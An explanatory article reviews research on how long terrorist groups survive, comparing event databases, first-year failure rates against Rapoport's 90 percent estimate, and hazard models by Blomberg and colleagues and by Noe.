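# How long terrorist organizations last and what predicts their survival

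## What a terrorist group is and how its lifespan is measured

A terrorist group is a non-state organization that uses violence against noncombatants for political ends. Some groups carry out a single attack and vanish, while others last for decades. In *On the Duration and Sustainability of Transnational Terrorist Organizations*, Blomberg, Engel and Sawyer count a span of 38 years for attacks by the Basque separatist group ETA (Euskadi Ta Askatasuna) and 31 years for those by the Irish Republican Army. Political scientists and economists study these lifespans partly because knowing which traits go with long life can help governments decide early which groups to worry about. The statistical tools come chiefly from research on how long businesses survive and how long people stay unemployed.

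Findings on the survival of terrorist groups differ considerably, and much of the difference comes from which organizations researchers count and when they consider each one to have begun and ended.

### Which organizations count

*How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008) defines terrorism as politically motivated violence against noncombatants that is meant to intimidate or frighten a target audience. It defines a terrorist group as a non-state entity that uses terrorism to reach its goals and has some command and control, however loose. It excludes governments because states have different resources and respond to different pressures. *Determinants of the Demise of Terrorist Organizations* (Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2012) excludes violence without a political or social objective, which it treats as ordinary crime, and attacks on an occupying army, because the victims are combatants.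 It includes groups that a state secretly funds or arms.

Organizations that do other things besides terrorism are harder to classify. Phillips writes in *Is the Taliban a Terrorist Group?* that some experts count only groups that use terrorism primarily or to a significant degree, and that by this standard the Afghan Taliban may fit better as a guerrilla or insurgent group. In *Terrorist Group Survival as a Measure of Effectiveness*, Phillips (2018) uses a broader definition that includes every subnational political organization that uses terrorism at all.

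The definition of a terrorist group affects measured lifespans. Excluding insurgent armies tends to lower the average because they are hard to eliminate, while requiring a minimum number of attacks tends to raise it by removing groups that struck once and disappeared. Phillips found in *What Is a Terrorist Group?* (2015) that many quantitative studies never define the term. Some samples come from official lists, such as the US government's list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations, which Phillips shows is unrepresentative enough to produce false generalizations.

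A researcher with a settled definition still has to decide which names refer to separate groups. One organization may use several aliases. Phillips (2017), in *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, points out that a lone attacker may claim a bombing in the name of a group that has no other members, and that an apparent group may be a cell or faction of a larger one. Gaibulloev and Sandler found the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba in their source under that name, as "Lashkar-e-Toiba" and as "LeT", and had to go through the whole list by hand to merge such variants. Each alias left unmerged adds a group that doesn't exist to the data, usually one with a very short recorded lifespan.

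The opposite mistake, counting many groups as one, also happens. Blomberg and colleagues' list of the 30 most active organizations includes "Arab/Palestinian guerillas", with a lifespan of 40 years, and "Colombian guerrillas", with 38. These look like catch-all labels for many bands of fighters, and 40 years is the full length of the data.

### Start and end dates

Jones and Libicki date a group's start from the first indication that it existed and was dedicated to violence. Researchers who work only from records of attacks have to use the first recorded attack, which can come much later. Al-Qaida took shape in the late 1980s, but Blomberg and colleagues date the start of its operations to 1995, so it appears several years younger in their data.

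End dates are harder to establish than start dates. One common rule is that a group ends when it stops appearing in the attack records. Blomberg and colleagues use a version of this rule, and they acknowledge that it counts an organization as having "died out" even if its members are alive and still affiliated but no longer attack. Jones and Libicki use the other common rule, which dates a group's end to the earliest evidence that it no longer existed or had given up terrorism, such as the police capturing most of its members or the group signing a peace agreement.

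The two rules give different results when a group pauses. ETA, Shining Path (a Maoist organization in Peru), and the Ejército Popular de Liberación in Colombia all suspended their attacks for a year or more without disbanding. Under a strict last-attack rule, each pause ends one group and each return starts another, so one long lifespan is recorded as two or three short ones. Gaibulloev and Sandler criticize earlier studies for this, including the one by Blomberg and colleagues, but the criticism seems to apply only partly to that study. Blomberg and colleagues treat a silence of up to two years as continuous activity, and they report that moving this cut-off changes little because few organizations stay dormant for long. Their table lists ETA and Shining Path once each, at 38 and 24 years.

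Looking for evidence of an ending also has a drawback, because it works only if someone noticed the ending. Newspapers report a peace agreement or a mass arrest, but a researcher may find nothing about how an obscure group ended after bombing one office, and must then infer the ending from the absence of further attacks. Miller, in *Patterns of Collective Desistance from Terrorism*, describes the field's two key measurement problems as deciding what counts as a perpetrator organization and what counts as its having stopped.

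Splits and mergers also make lifespan hard to measure. When members leave to join a stronger group or found a new one, Jones and Libicki record an end, since nobody attacks under the old name any more. They exclude these cases when they tally the causes of endings, which leaves 268 groups. Phillips counts 405 ended groups in the same data, so apparently about a third of the endings were splits or mergers, after which the members went on fighting under another name. The data therefore measure how long an organization lasts under its name, which may be much shorter than the time its members spend fighting.

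A terrorist group can end without being defeated. Of the 371 groups that ended in Gaibulloev and Sandler's sample, 25 won and 106 moved into ordinary politics. Statistical papers call all of these endings "failures", a term from engineering studies of machine parts, so the word does not imply defeat in their results.

### The three event databases

Most studies of terrorist groups' lifespans start from an event database, a list of attacks that records the date, place and, if known, perpetrator of each. Nearly all the figures come from three such databases.

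The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism in Oklahoma City produced the RAND-MIPT Terrorism Incident database. It begins in 1968, but until 1998 it covered only international incidents. A group that attacked only at home in the 1970s may therefore be missing. Jones and Libicki took group names from the database and coded each group's start, end, goals, ideology and size. Their dataset contains 648 groups from 1968 to 2006. Gaibulloev and Sandler reused this work for their own dataset, which contains 586 groups from 1970 to 2007.

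ITERATE (International Terrorism: Attributes of Terrorist Events) covers only transnational terrorism, which means attacks whose perpetrators, victims, location or consequences cross a national border. It includes the September 11 attacks but not the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Phillips notes that transnational terrorism more often involves a local attack on a foreign target, such as a consulate, than travel abroad by the attackers. The version that Blomberg and colleagues used has more than 16,000 incidents from 1968 to 2007 and 1,414 named organizations. It has no information on a group's size, leadership or funding, and the perpetrator is unknown for 35 percent of the sample. A group that stops claiming its attacks, or turns from foreign targets to domestic ones, drops out of ITERATE while still active, so its recorded end date can be too early.

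The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) belongs to START, a research consortium based at the University of Maryland, and covers domestic and international attacks from 1970 onward. LaFree and Dugan (2007), in *Introducing the Global Terrorism Database*, identified the restriction to international events as one of the major problems with earlier databases. The GTD records up to 120 attributes of each incident, including the name of the perpetrator group where possible. START applies several coded criteria rather than a single definition of terrorism, and users filter out the incidents they do not want. If they filter lightly, the Medellín and Cali drug cartels count as terrorist groups. Different teams have also collected the data at different times, so a minor group could seem to appear or vanish because the collectors had changed. For example, analysts at the University of New Haven gathered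 the data on attacks from April 2008 to October 2011, and START staff merged it with the rest.

When Phillips compared the sources in 2017, the largest set of groups drawn from the GTD was Miller's, with 2,437 organizations, about four times as many as the RAND-based sets. Phillips found that groups in the smaller sets generally last longer. The smaller sets probably miss small, short-lived groups, while the larger ones probably include aliases and cells that were never separate groups. Nobody knows which set is most accurate, so every figure for early failure is uncertain, including the political scientist David Rapoport's well-known 1992 estimate that perhaps 90 percent of groups fail within a year.

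### Survival, hazard and censoring

Once the dates are settled, researchers describe lifespans with two linked quantities. The survival function, S(t), is the share of all groups ever started that last beyond year t. The hazard, h(t), is the chance that a group still active at the start of year t ends during that year, so it is calculated only from the groups that remain.

| Year of life | Active at start of year | End during year | Hazard | Survival at end of year |
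|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50/100 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 10/50 = 0.20 | 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 |

To survive two years a group has to get through the first and then the second, so the yearly chances of getting through multiply:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The hazard in this example falls from 0.50 to 0.20. Statisticians call a change in the hazard with age duration dependence, which is negative if the hazard falls as groups grow older and positive if it rises. Blomberg and colleagues summarize it with a single number, p, from the Weibull model, a standard formula in which the hazard at age t is proportional to t raised to the power p − 1. The hazard falls with age if p is below 1, rises if p is above 1, and stays constant if p is exactly 1. The average hazard can fall even if no individual group becomes less likely to end as it ages. If half of the 100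 groups had little chance of lasting from the start, their early collapse alone would bring the average down.

Forty of the 100 groups are still active after year two. If the data stop there, their full lifespans are unknown, and statisticians call such groups censored. Leaving them out makes the average lifespan too short, because they are the groups that lasted longest. If a group that ends in its first year counts as one year and a group that ends in its second counts as two, the 60 ended groups average 70/60, or about 1.2 years. If each of the other 40 goes on to reach ten years, the true average is (70 + 400)/100 = 4.7 years. Treating all 40 as having ended when the data stopped also gives too low an average, 1.5 years.

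The bias affects research in this field because many groups are still active when the data end, including 215 of the 586 in Gaibulloev and Sandler's sample. Phillips calculates an average life of 7 years for the groups in the Jones and Libicki data that had ended. Gaibulloev and Sandler, working largely from the same data, give an average of about 10 years for their whole sample. The samples differ a little, but most of the gap probably comes from including the active groups. Even 10 years is too low if it includes those groups' lives only up to 2007.

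Calculating the hazard gets around the problem because it uses every year in which researchers observed a censored group survive. Suppose 20 of the 40 survivors formed so late that the data cover only their first two years. They count among the groups at risk in years one and two, then leave the calculation without counting as ended. Year three starts with the other 20. If 4 of those end, the hazard is 4/20 = 0.20 and survival falls from 0.40 to 0.32. The method assumes that censored groups would have fared about as well as those still observed, which may be false if, say, recently formed groups face better policing.

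Researchers use hazard regressions to find which traits are associated with a group's survival. They treat each year of each group's life as a separate observation, record whether the group ended that year, and estimate how much a trait such as size or religion raises or lowers the chance of ending when the other measured traits are equal. The results are associations, not proof of cause, because traits aren't randomly assigned and survival can itself affect a trait. For instance, Gaibulloev and Sandler measure size by peak membership, and groups that last longer have more time to grow.

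## How many groups end within their first year

The best-known figure for early failure comes from "Terrorism", an encyclopedia article that David Rapoport published in 1992. Rapoport wrote that modern terrorist organizations, unlike ancient ones, are short-lived, and that "perhaps as many as 90 percent" fail to complete a year. Rapoport added that nearly half of the groups that survived their first year were gone by their tenth. Nobody had yet built a global data set of terrorist groups, so the 90 percent was an informed guess.

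Later writers often dropped the "perhaps". Phillips found the estimate in dozens of books and articles, including work by prominent scholars such as Bruce Hoffman, Jessica Stern and Audrey Kurth Cronin, who added that the figure needed updating. Some writers cited it second-hand, some gave no source, and one credited Rapoport with saying "well over 90 percent". *Only the Bad Die Young* (Suttmoeller, Chermak and Freilich, 2016), a study of far-right extremist groups, states as fact that terrorist and extremist groups usually form and die in less than a year. A few researchers reported in footnotes that their own data contradicted the estimate, but others kept repeating it.

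Phillips points out that if nearly all groups ended within a year, researchers might do better to study the wider movements that groups come from, and governments would often have no need to kill or capture the leaders of groups that were about to collapse.

Rapoport later narrowed the claim. The 2004 edition of the encyclopedia article applies the 90 percent figure only to "third-wave" groups, meaning the left-wing groups of the New Left period, which is the third of four periods in Rapoport's *Four Waves of Modern Terrorism* (2006). It gives no figure for terrorist groups in general. It describes ethnic groups as the most durable, because their constituencies are the most stable, and suggests that religious groups may outlast those of earlier waves. Most scholars who cite the 1992 article seem to have missed the change.

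### Eight data sets compared

Phillips tested Rapoport's 1992 estimate against the eight largest data sets that aim to cover every terrorist group in the world. Phillips left out data sets that require a minimum number of attacks, because including them would have biased the test against the estimate.

Four of the eight lists are those by Jones and Libicki, Blomberg and colleagues, Gaibulloev and Sandler, and Miller. Jodi Vittori (2009) drew a random sample of 100 groups from the 897 in the Terrorism Knowledge Base, which combined the RAND-MIPT data with a database of American terrorism indictments. Laura Dugan (2012) and Joseph Young and Dugan (2014) extracted lists from the Global Terrorism Database (GTD). Phillips compiled the eighth for a 2014 study, using the Terrorism Knowledge Base, the GTD and searches of news archives.

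| Data set | Groups | Years | Source | Share lasting one year or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Libicki | 648 | 1968–2006 | RAND | 25% |
| Gaibulloev and Sandler | 586 | 1970–2007 | RAND, Jones and Libicki | 26% |
| Phillips | 633 | 1987–2005 | RAND, GTD | 28% |
| Vittori | 100 | 1968–2007 | RAND | 59% |
| Blomberg and colleagues | 1,414 | 1968–2007 | ITERATE | 67% |
| Young and Dugan | 2,223 | 1970–2010 | GTD | 68% |
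| Miller | 2,437 | 1970–2013 | GTD | 71% |
| Dugan | 2,013 | 1970–2007 | GTD | 74% |

(Phillips gives Dugan's total as both 2,013 and 2,103. The smaller number is almost certainly right, because Dugan counted 1,493 groups that were active for less than a year, and 1,493 is 74 percent only of 2,013.)

Across the eight data sets, the share of groups that lasted one year or less ranges from 25 to 74 percent, with an unweighted average of 52 percent. None of the rates is close to Rapoport's 90 percent, though five are above half. "One year or less" is also slightly broader than Rapoport's "less than a year", which should, if anything, bring the rates closer to his estimate.

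The 52 percent average, which people tend to use as a single replacement for the 90 percent figure, is a weak estimate because no data set has a rate near it. Three cluster around a quarter and four around 70 percent, and only Vittori's sample is at all close to the average. The average also gives Vittori's 100 groups the same weight as Miller's 2,437. Weighting each data set by its number of groups raises the average to about 62 percent.

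Neither average accounts for the heavy overlap among the eight data sets. Gaibulloev and Sandler started from Jones and Libicki's list. Young and Dugan refined Dugan's list, and Miller drew on the same database a few years later. An obscure group that bombed one office in 1975 and disappeared may appear in several of the eight, and each appearance counts as another early failure. The eight data sets are therefore closer to three separate measurements, one for each of the main event databases.

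### Why the rates differ so much

The three lowest rates come from data sets that use RAND records and the three highest from data sets that use the GTD. But how researchers select groups from a database seems to matter at least as much as which database they use. Miller's article covers 2,437 organizations that attacked between 1970 and 2013, while Miller's dissertation analyzes only 632 from the same database and years. *Introducing Extended Data on Terrorist Groups (EDTG), 1970 to 2016* (Hou, Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2020) also links its list to the GTD and includes 760 groups over a slightly longer period. A list based on the GTD can therefore be about as short as the RAND-based ones.

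About 162 of Jones and Libicki's 648 groups lasted a year or less, as did about 1,730 of Miller's 2,437. If every group on the shorter list is also on the longer one, with the same dates, then Miller's list has about 1,790 additional groups, of which about 1,570, or 88 percent, lasted a year or less. This calculation is rough, since Miller's data run seven years longer and the two projects date groups differently. Still, it suggests that Rapoport's estimate is nearly right for the obscure groups that only the long lists contain, and badly wrong for the better-documented groups on the short ones.

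Some of those additional names are surely real groups, which the shorter lists probably miss because of the details researchers try to collect. Hou and colleagues, for example, recorded each group's ideology, main goals, base country and peak size, among other things. A group that made one phone call to a newspaper after one bombing leaves little to record under those headings, and a researcher may reasonably drop it. As a result, groups will tend to look more durable in projects that collect more information about each one.

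Other names on the long lists are generic labels rather than organizations. According to *Global Terrorism Database 1.1, 1970-1997*, the archive record for the database's early decades, its "terrorist groups" include "rebels" and "student protesters" alongside specific named groups. Leaving such labels in a list of groups can make the first-year failure rate too high or too low. "Student protesters" may appear in one country in one year and never again, which adds a false early failure, while "rebels" may recur for decades and look like a long-lived group. Drug cartels probably lower the rate because many of them last, while aliases raise it.

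The Big Allied and Dangerous data set, another START project, selects groups more strictly. According to START's *Data Collection Methodology*, a group qualifies if, between 1998 and 2012, it committed at least one terrorist attack by the GTD's criteria, sought or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or caused at least 25 battle deaths in an insurgency. It must also be an organization, which excludes individuals, generic groups such as "Chechens", and ad hoc groups that lack basic organizational features such as clear boundaries. This removes many false entries, but it also removes some real attempts to form a group that failed before the members had organized much, which should be counted as early failures.

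Selection does not fully explain the differences between these rates. Vittori's sample comes mainly from RAND data, yet 59 percent of its groups ended within a year, more than twice the rate in the other RAND-based lists. Chance could shift the rate in a sample of 100 by about ten percentage points either way, far too little to explain the gap. The length of the list Vittori sampled from, 897 names against Jones and Libicki's 648, could explain only part of it. Even if all 249 extra groups had ended within a year, the rate for the full list would have risen only to about 46 percent. Vittori probably also dated some of the same groups differently. Dating can affect the rate because a group with a single attack lasts only a day if its dates come from attack records alone.

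Dating groups by attack records also affects Blomberg and colleagues' rate of 67 percent. ITERATE covers only transnational attacks, so a group that fought at home for twenty years and bombed one foreign consulate counts as an early failure. Their figure reflects how long groups remain active in international terrorism, and the groups themselves must last longer on average.

The GTD-based figures, at least, have long been stable. Live Science's *New Database Debunks Terrorism Myths* reported an early tally in which about 75 percent of groups formed between 1970 and 1997 lasted no more than a year, close to what Dugan found with ten more years of data. Live Science presented this as a surprise, describing terrorist groups as "not so long-lived". Phillips later used rates from the same database to argue that groups are more durable than people think. A rate of 70-odd percent may seem low to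 readers who know Rapoport's figure of 90 percent, and high to those who don't.

The right rate depends on what an analyst already knows about the group. If an unfamiliar name has just appeared in a claim of responsibility, the GTD-based rate of about 70 percent is the better guide, because that list contains many such names. A group with known leaders, members and aims is more like those on the RAND-based lists, about a quarter of which end in their first year.

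### Survival to the tenth year

Rapoport also claimed that nearly half of the groups that survive their first year are gone by their tenth. This claim gets much less attention than his other one but has held up better. Phillips checked it in four data sets. The share of first-year survivors that did not reach their tenth year was 35 percent in Gaibulloev and Sandler's data, 58 percent in Phillips's, 62 percent in Jones and Libicki's and 78 percent in Dugan's.

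The gap between 35 and 62 percent is odd, because Gaibulloev and Sandler reused so much of Jones and Libicki's work. The likely reason is censoring, since some groups were still active when the data ended. About 486 of Jones and Libicki's groups survived their first year. Jones and Libicki counted 404 groups that had ended by 2006, including 136 that splintered. About 162 of the 404 ended in their first year, which leaves about 242 that ended later. That is only half of the 486 survivors, so 62 percent of the survivors cannot have ended before their tenth year. The 62 percent figure is probably too high because it either leaves out groups that were still active or counts young active groups as failures. The 35 percent figure is probably too low, if it counts every young active group as a success even though some of them will have ended before turning ten. The true share for these groups should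 lie between the two figures, and "nearly half" is well within that range.

Combining the first-year and ten-year figures gives the share of all groups that reach their tenth year:

| Source of the figures | Survive the first year | Reach the tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Rapoport's 1992 estimate | 10 of 100 | about 5 of 100 |
| Dugan | 26 of 100 | about 6 of 100 |
| Jones and Libicki | 75 of 100 | about 29 of 100 |
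| Phillips | 72 of 100 | about 30 of 100 |
| Gaibulloev and Sandler | 74 of 100 | about 48 of 100 |

Rapoport's two figures together imply a ten-year survival rate very close to the one in Dugan's list, but they put too many of the failures in the first year and too few in the following nine. The RAND-based lists are very different, with between a quarter and a half of groups lasting ten years.

All of these data sets contain many groups that lasted between one and ten years. In Gaibulloev and Sandler's data, about as many groups ended between their first and tenth years as in their first year. Phillips notes that case studies concentrate on organizations that have lasted for decades, so researchers know relatively little about groups that carry out attacks for a few years and then stop.

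### First-year rates by ideology

Four of the eight data sets record each group's motivation, which allows a check on Rapoport's narrower claim from 2004. Phillips reports these first-year failure rates:

| Data set | Left-wing | Ethnic | Religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Libicki | 29% | 18% | 27% |
| Gaibulloev and Sandler | 30% | 27% | 21% |
| Phillips | 33% | 12% | 17% |
| Vittori | 67% | 61% | 55% |

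Left-wing groups fail most often in all four, so Rapoport was right about the order, but no left-wing rate is near 90 percent and several of the gaps are small. The three-point gap between left-wing and ethnic groups in Gaibulloev and Sandler's data amounts to six or seven groups.

The figures for ethnic and religious groups are less reliable. Religious groups are less likely than ethnic ones to end within their first year in Gaibulloev and Sandler's data but more likely to in Jones and Libicki's, even though the first data set borrows heavily from the second. Phillips may have swapped the two Jones and Libicki figures, which are 18 percent for ethnic groups and 27 percent for religious ones. Phillips's article says that the difference between left-wing and ethnic groups is small in three of the four data sets, which would fit better if the ethnic rate in Jones and Libicki's data were 27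 percent.

None of the four data sets is one of the large GTD-based lists. If left-wing groups on those lists also fail more often than others, their failure rate must be above the overall rate of about 70 percent, and it might approach 90. Rapoport's 2004 claim therefore has not been tested on the data most likely to support it.

Phillips finds that right-wing groups are especially unlikely to end in their first year, which is surprising because Rapoport's theory gives no reason to expect it. However, Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019), in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, count only 42 right-wing groups among Jones and Libicki's 648, compared with 234 left-wing, 230 nationalist and 142 religious groups.

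Gaibulloev and Sandler also followed 103 groups that emerged after 2001. By the end of 2006, almost 44 percent of the left-wing and nationalist groups had ceased to exist, compared with about 30 percent of the religious ones. The oldest groups had started about five years earlier and the youngest only months earlier, so these are not first-year rates. Religion may not explain the difference. Of the 52 religious groups on Jones and Libicki's list that started between 2001 and 2006, 23 emerged in Iraq after the invasion, and a civil war may keep a group going whatever its members believe. Regression models can control for some of these conditions, and their results on ideology are mixed.

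### Groups founded and groups active

Early failure is easy to underestimate because the groups active at any given time are mostly long-lived ones. Suppose that ten groups start every year, of which nine last one year and one lasts twenty. Ninety percent of all groups then fail within a year, as in Rapoport's estimate. But the groups active in a given year include nine short-lived ones and twenty long-lived ones, one from each of the last twenty years. Long-lived groups therefore make up 20 of the 29 active groups, or 69 percent.

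Both percentages are correct. The 90 percent figure covers all groups founded, so it is the better guide to a new group's prospects. The 69 percent figure covers active groups, which are the ones a newspaper reader or an intelligence analyst would notice. The figures differ because of what statisticians call length bias. A group that lasts twenty years has twenty times as many chances to appear on a list of active groups as a group that lasts one year.

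The example assumes that the same number of groups start every year, but the number varies. According to Gaibulloev and Sandler, an average of 14.3 groups on Jones and Libicki's list started each year from 1968 to 2000, and 21.7 from 2001 to 2006. A sudden increase in new groups makes the active population look more fragile. If twenty groups start this year in the example, with the same one-in-ten chance of lasting, only 21 of the 39 active groups, or 54 percent, are long-lived.

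A fall in the number of new groups has the opposite effect, which makes the most recent counts harder to interpret. Wessel (2025), in *How Terrorism Ends*, used the GTD to count the groups active in each year from 2000 to 2020. The number peaked in 2016 and then declined, which Wessel takes as a sign that many organizations have ended in recent years. That may be right, but many groups end every year, and the count can fall simply because fewer new ones replace them. In the example, if no groups start next year, the number active drops from 29 to 19, even though every existing group lasts as long as it otherwise would have. To tell whether groups have become shorter-lived since 2016, researchers would need to follow the groups founded in each year separately.

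## How the risk of ending changes with a group's age

Tracking groups from their founding also shows whether older groups are less likely to end than new ones. Many groups end early, but it is less clear how the risk changes for those that survive. It could keep falling as they gain experience, or rise as founders grow old and causes lose their appeal. Blomberg and colleagues found that the risk rises with age for groups that attack more than once. Noe (2013), in *Micro-Level Impacts of Conflict and the Duration of Armed Groups*, found that it falls for about the first fifteen years. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which groups the two studies include and how they define a group's end.

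### Estimates from transnational attacks

Blomberg and colleagues studied how likely groups were to carry out another transnational attack in a later year. More than half of the groups in their data attacked only once, and the researchers call these "one-hit wonders." They predicted that the risk of ending would fall with age if the sample included one-hit wonders, but rise with age among repeat attackers. They expected the rise for the same reasons that established companies fail: managers leave, and technology and products become obsolete.

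They fitted four standard formulas to the lifespans. The exponential model assumes that the hazard never changes. The Weibull model lets it rise or fall, but only in one direction. The log-logistic and log-normal models can also produce a hazard that rises at first and then falls. The Weibull, log-logistic and log-normal curves came out with similar shapes, so Blomberg and colleagues used the Weibull for their main results. Its hazard is

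h(t) = λ × p × t^(p − 1)

where t is the group's age, λ sets the overall level of risk, and p is the shape parameter, below 1 for a falling hazard and above 1 for a rising one. The hazard at ten years is 10^(p − 1) times the hazard at one year, whatever the value of λ. If p is 0.5, a ten-year-old group faces about a third of the risk of a one-year-old. If p is 1.5, it faces more than three times the risk. The matching survival function is S(t) = exp(−λ × t^p), so half of all groups have ended by the age of (0.693/λ)^(1/p), which is the median lifespan.

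In the models that covered all groups together and included no other variables, the median lifespan was 1.7 to 3 years. In every one of these models that let p vary, p was below one, which means that the hazard fell as groups aged. It fell most steeply in the first year. Blomberg and colleagues then controlled for how much violence each group committed and for conditions in the countries it attacked. Each range below covers four versions of the Weibull model with different controls.

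| Sample | Period | p | Hazard at ten years ÷ hazard at one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 1968–2007 | 0.96 to 1.03 | 0.91 to 1.07 |
| All groups | 1991–2007 | 0.97 to 1.11 | 0.93 to 1.29 |
| Repeat attackers | 1968–2007 | 1.25 to 1.36 | 1.8 to 2.3 |
| Repeat attackers | 1991–2007 | 1.24 to 1.50 | 1.7 to 3.2 |

Repeat attackers had a median lifespan of 5.2 to 7.3 years, about twice the median for all groups. Their risk of ending rose with age in every version of the analysis. When Blomberg and colleagues counted only attacks that killed or injured someone, p for repeat attackers reached 1.59.

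For all groups, the risk of ending falls with age much less than the paper's summary suggests. Even with p at 0.96, the lowest value in the table, a ten-year-old group is only 9 percent less likely to end in a given year than a one-year-old group. In three of the eight versions p is above one, which means the risk rises with age. The steep decline appears only in the models without controls.

In the same models, groups that attacked richer and more populous countries lasted slightly longer. The coefficient on the logarithm of income per person is 0.348 years, which implies that a 10 percent rise in income goes with about 12 extra days of life. Blomberg and colleagues put the figure at about four months, but this seems to be a mistake, because a gain that large would take an almost threefold rise in income. The regional results are unstable. Attacking in sub-Saharan Africa goes with 0.6 extra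 years of life in one model, 2.7 extra in another, and 3.4 fewer in one of the models for 1991–2007.

### Problems with the rising hazard

A group counts as a repeat attacker only if it lasts long enough to attack again. Leaving out one-attack groups removes most of the endings that come soon after a first attack, so the hazard starts low and appears to rise. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge that this exclusion raises p "by construction", but still conclude that established groups "predictably obsolesce over time".

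A rough calculation suggests that the selection could produce nearly all of the effect. It assumes that every repeat attacker survives its first year and then faces a constant hazard, with a median lifespan of 5.3 years. Although the hazard doesn't rise with age after the first year, the best-fitting Weibull curve has a p of about 1.28, well within the range of estimates for 1968–2007. A median of 7.3 years gives a p of about 1.21, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the highest estimate for 1991–2007, which is 1.50. The real effect of selection is probably somewhat smaller than this calculation suggests, because some groups attacked twice within a year and then stopped.

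Some of the remaining rise may come from the end of the Cold War. Blomberg and colleagues report that terrorism afterwards ran at about 40 percent of its level in the 1980s. Groups formed in the early 1970s were nearly twenty years old when the Cold War ended. If they ended because they lost their sponsors or their cause, this would appear as an effect of age in a model that includes only age. One version of the model for repeat attackers controls for the calendar year, but the article doesn't report its value of p.

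Counting a group as ended once it goes more than two years without a transnational attack causes a different problem, because groups that seldom attack abroad or hit foreigners will soon appear to have ended while they still exist. Suppose two groups never disband, and one has a 20 percent chance of carrying out such an attack in any year while the other has an 80 percent chance. After a year with an attack, the chance of three years in a row without one is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, for the first group and less than 1 percent for the second.

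When researchers count a group as ended after three years without an attack, its risk of ending can appear to fall with age. Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, studied attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2008 and found that groups attack more often as they gain members and experience. Older groups are then less likely to go three years without an attack, so their recorded risk of ending falls even if their real chance of disbanding stays the same.

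Noe makes a similar criticism using the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a guerrilla army active throughout the period. Blomberg and colleagues record it as lasting 29 years, with 67 attacks. Noe puts the true number of attacks in the thousands and says nearly all of them are missing from the data because they involved no foreigners.

### Estimates from group histories

Noe used the Terrorist Organization Profiles, a collection of more than 860 group histories that the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism compiled until 2008. Noe took many end dates from Jones and Libicki, checked most entries by hand, and assumed that a group had ended if there was no information on its status and no sign of activity for five years. Noe left out more than 200 entries, including cover names, street gangs, groups founded before 1960, and Greek anarchist cells that carried out one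 attack and then disappeared. Of the remaining 645 groups, which include large rebel armies, 435 had ended.

Noe also avoided the Weibull formula. The records give only the year in which a group started or ended, and many groups last just a few years, so a formula for continuous time suits them badly. Noe instead divided a group's life into seven intervals (year 1, year 2, years 3–5, 6–10, 11–15, 16–25 and 26–40) and estimated a separate level of risk for each:

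h(j) = 1 − exp(−exp(β·x + γ_j))

Here h(j) is the chance that a group ends in a year within interval j, x stands for the traits of the group and its base country, β for the effects of those traits, and γ_j for the level of risk in that interval. Each γ_j can take any value, so the risk can fall, level off and rise again.

The estimated hazard is nearly 25 percent in the first year and then drops quickly. The 645 groups existed for a combined 6,985 years, which suggests that if a quarter of them ended in their first year, the rest ended at an average rate of about 4 percent a year. That drop is far steeper than a Weibull curve with p at 0.96 can produce. The Weibull has one p for a group's whole life, so it cannot combine a sudden early drop with a long flat stretch. Noe found the drop even after removing many one-attack names, so it doesn't come only from names that may never have belonged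 to real organizations.

After about fifteen years the hazard rises slightly, but few groups in the sample lived that long, so the estimate is rough. Even if the rise is real, part of it comes from groups that stopped fighting by agreement, so it may not mean that old groups decay. Noe estimated the hazard separately for three kinds of ending. The risk of splintering or disappearing is very high at first and then falls sharply. The risk of defeat by police or soldiers is also highest at the start but increases again later, perhaps because governments devote more effort to groups that persist. The chance of a peace agreement or a move into politics grows with age. Among the groups that had ended, those that splintered or disappeared had lasted 4 years on average, defeated groups 8 years, groups that ended through politics 13 years, and victorious groups 15.

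### Tougher groups or fewer fragile ones

Two processes could explain a falling hazard. Each group may become harder to destroy as it ages because it gains experience, recruits and supporters. Some groups may also be fragile from the start and end quickly, so the ones that survive are mostly durable.

To see how much sorting alone can lower the average hazard, suppose 100 groups start together. Sixty are fragile, with a constant yearly hazard of 0.8, and 40 are durable, with a constant yearly hazard of 0.1.

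| Year | Fragile groups at start | Durable groups at start | Groups ending in the year | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 48 + 4 = 52 | 52/100 = 52% |
| 2 | 12 | 36 | 9.6 + 3.6 = 13.2 | 13.2/48 = 27.5% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 32.4 | 1.92 + 3.24 = 5.16 | 5.16/34.8 = 14.8% |

(The fractions are averages over many repetitions.)

A researcher who could not tell the two kinds apart would see the risk fall by almost three-quarters in two years. As the last fragile groups ended, the pooled hazard would keep falling toward 10 percent, the hazard of the durable groups. The pooled hazard can fall even if groups are getting weaker. If the durable groups' hazard rose from 10 to 12 to 14 percent over the three years, the pooled hazard would still drop from 52 to 29 to 19 percent.

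Toughening could produce the same counts. If all 100 groups were identical, and each had a 52 percent risk of ending in its first year, 27.5 percent in its second if it survived that long, and 14.8 percent in its third if it survived that long, the yearly counts would be the same. A list of how many groups end at each age therefore can't show which explanation is right, however long or accurate it is.

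Noe concludes that efforts against a group should be most effective soon after its founding. This makes sense if groups toughen with age, because each year of delay makes a group harder to defeat. If sorting explains the fall in risk, some early efforts are spent on groups that would soon have ended anyway. In the example, suppose the police break up ten groups at random at the start of year one. On average six are fragile, and about five of those would have ended within the year without police action. At the start of year three, more than nine of the ten would be durable. Acting early would still prevent attacks in the meantime, but much of its value would depend on recognizing the durable groups. The same uncertainty affects claims that killing or capturing leaders works better against young groups.

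Noe tried to separate the two explanations by adding a random term to the model for unrecorded differences between groups, such as the skill of their leaders. The test detected such differences in almost none of the regressions. That would favor toughening if the test were reliable, but Noe notes that it may have missed real differences, in which case the falling hazard would still partly reflect sorting. Because each group has only one lifespan, the result also depends heavily on the mathematical form the researcher assumes for the hidden differences.

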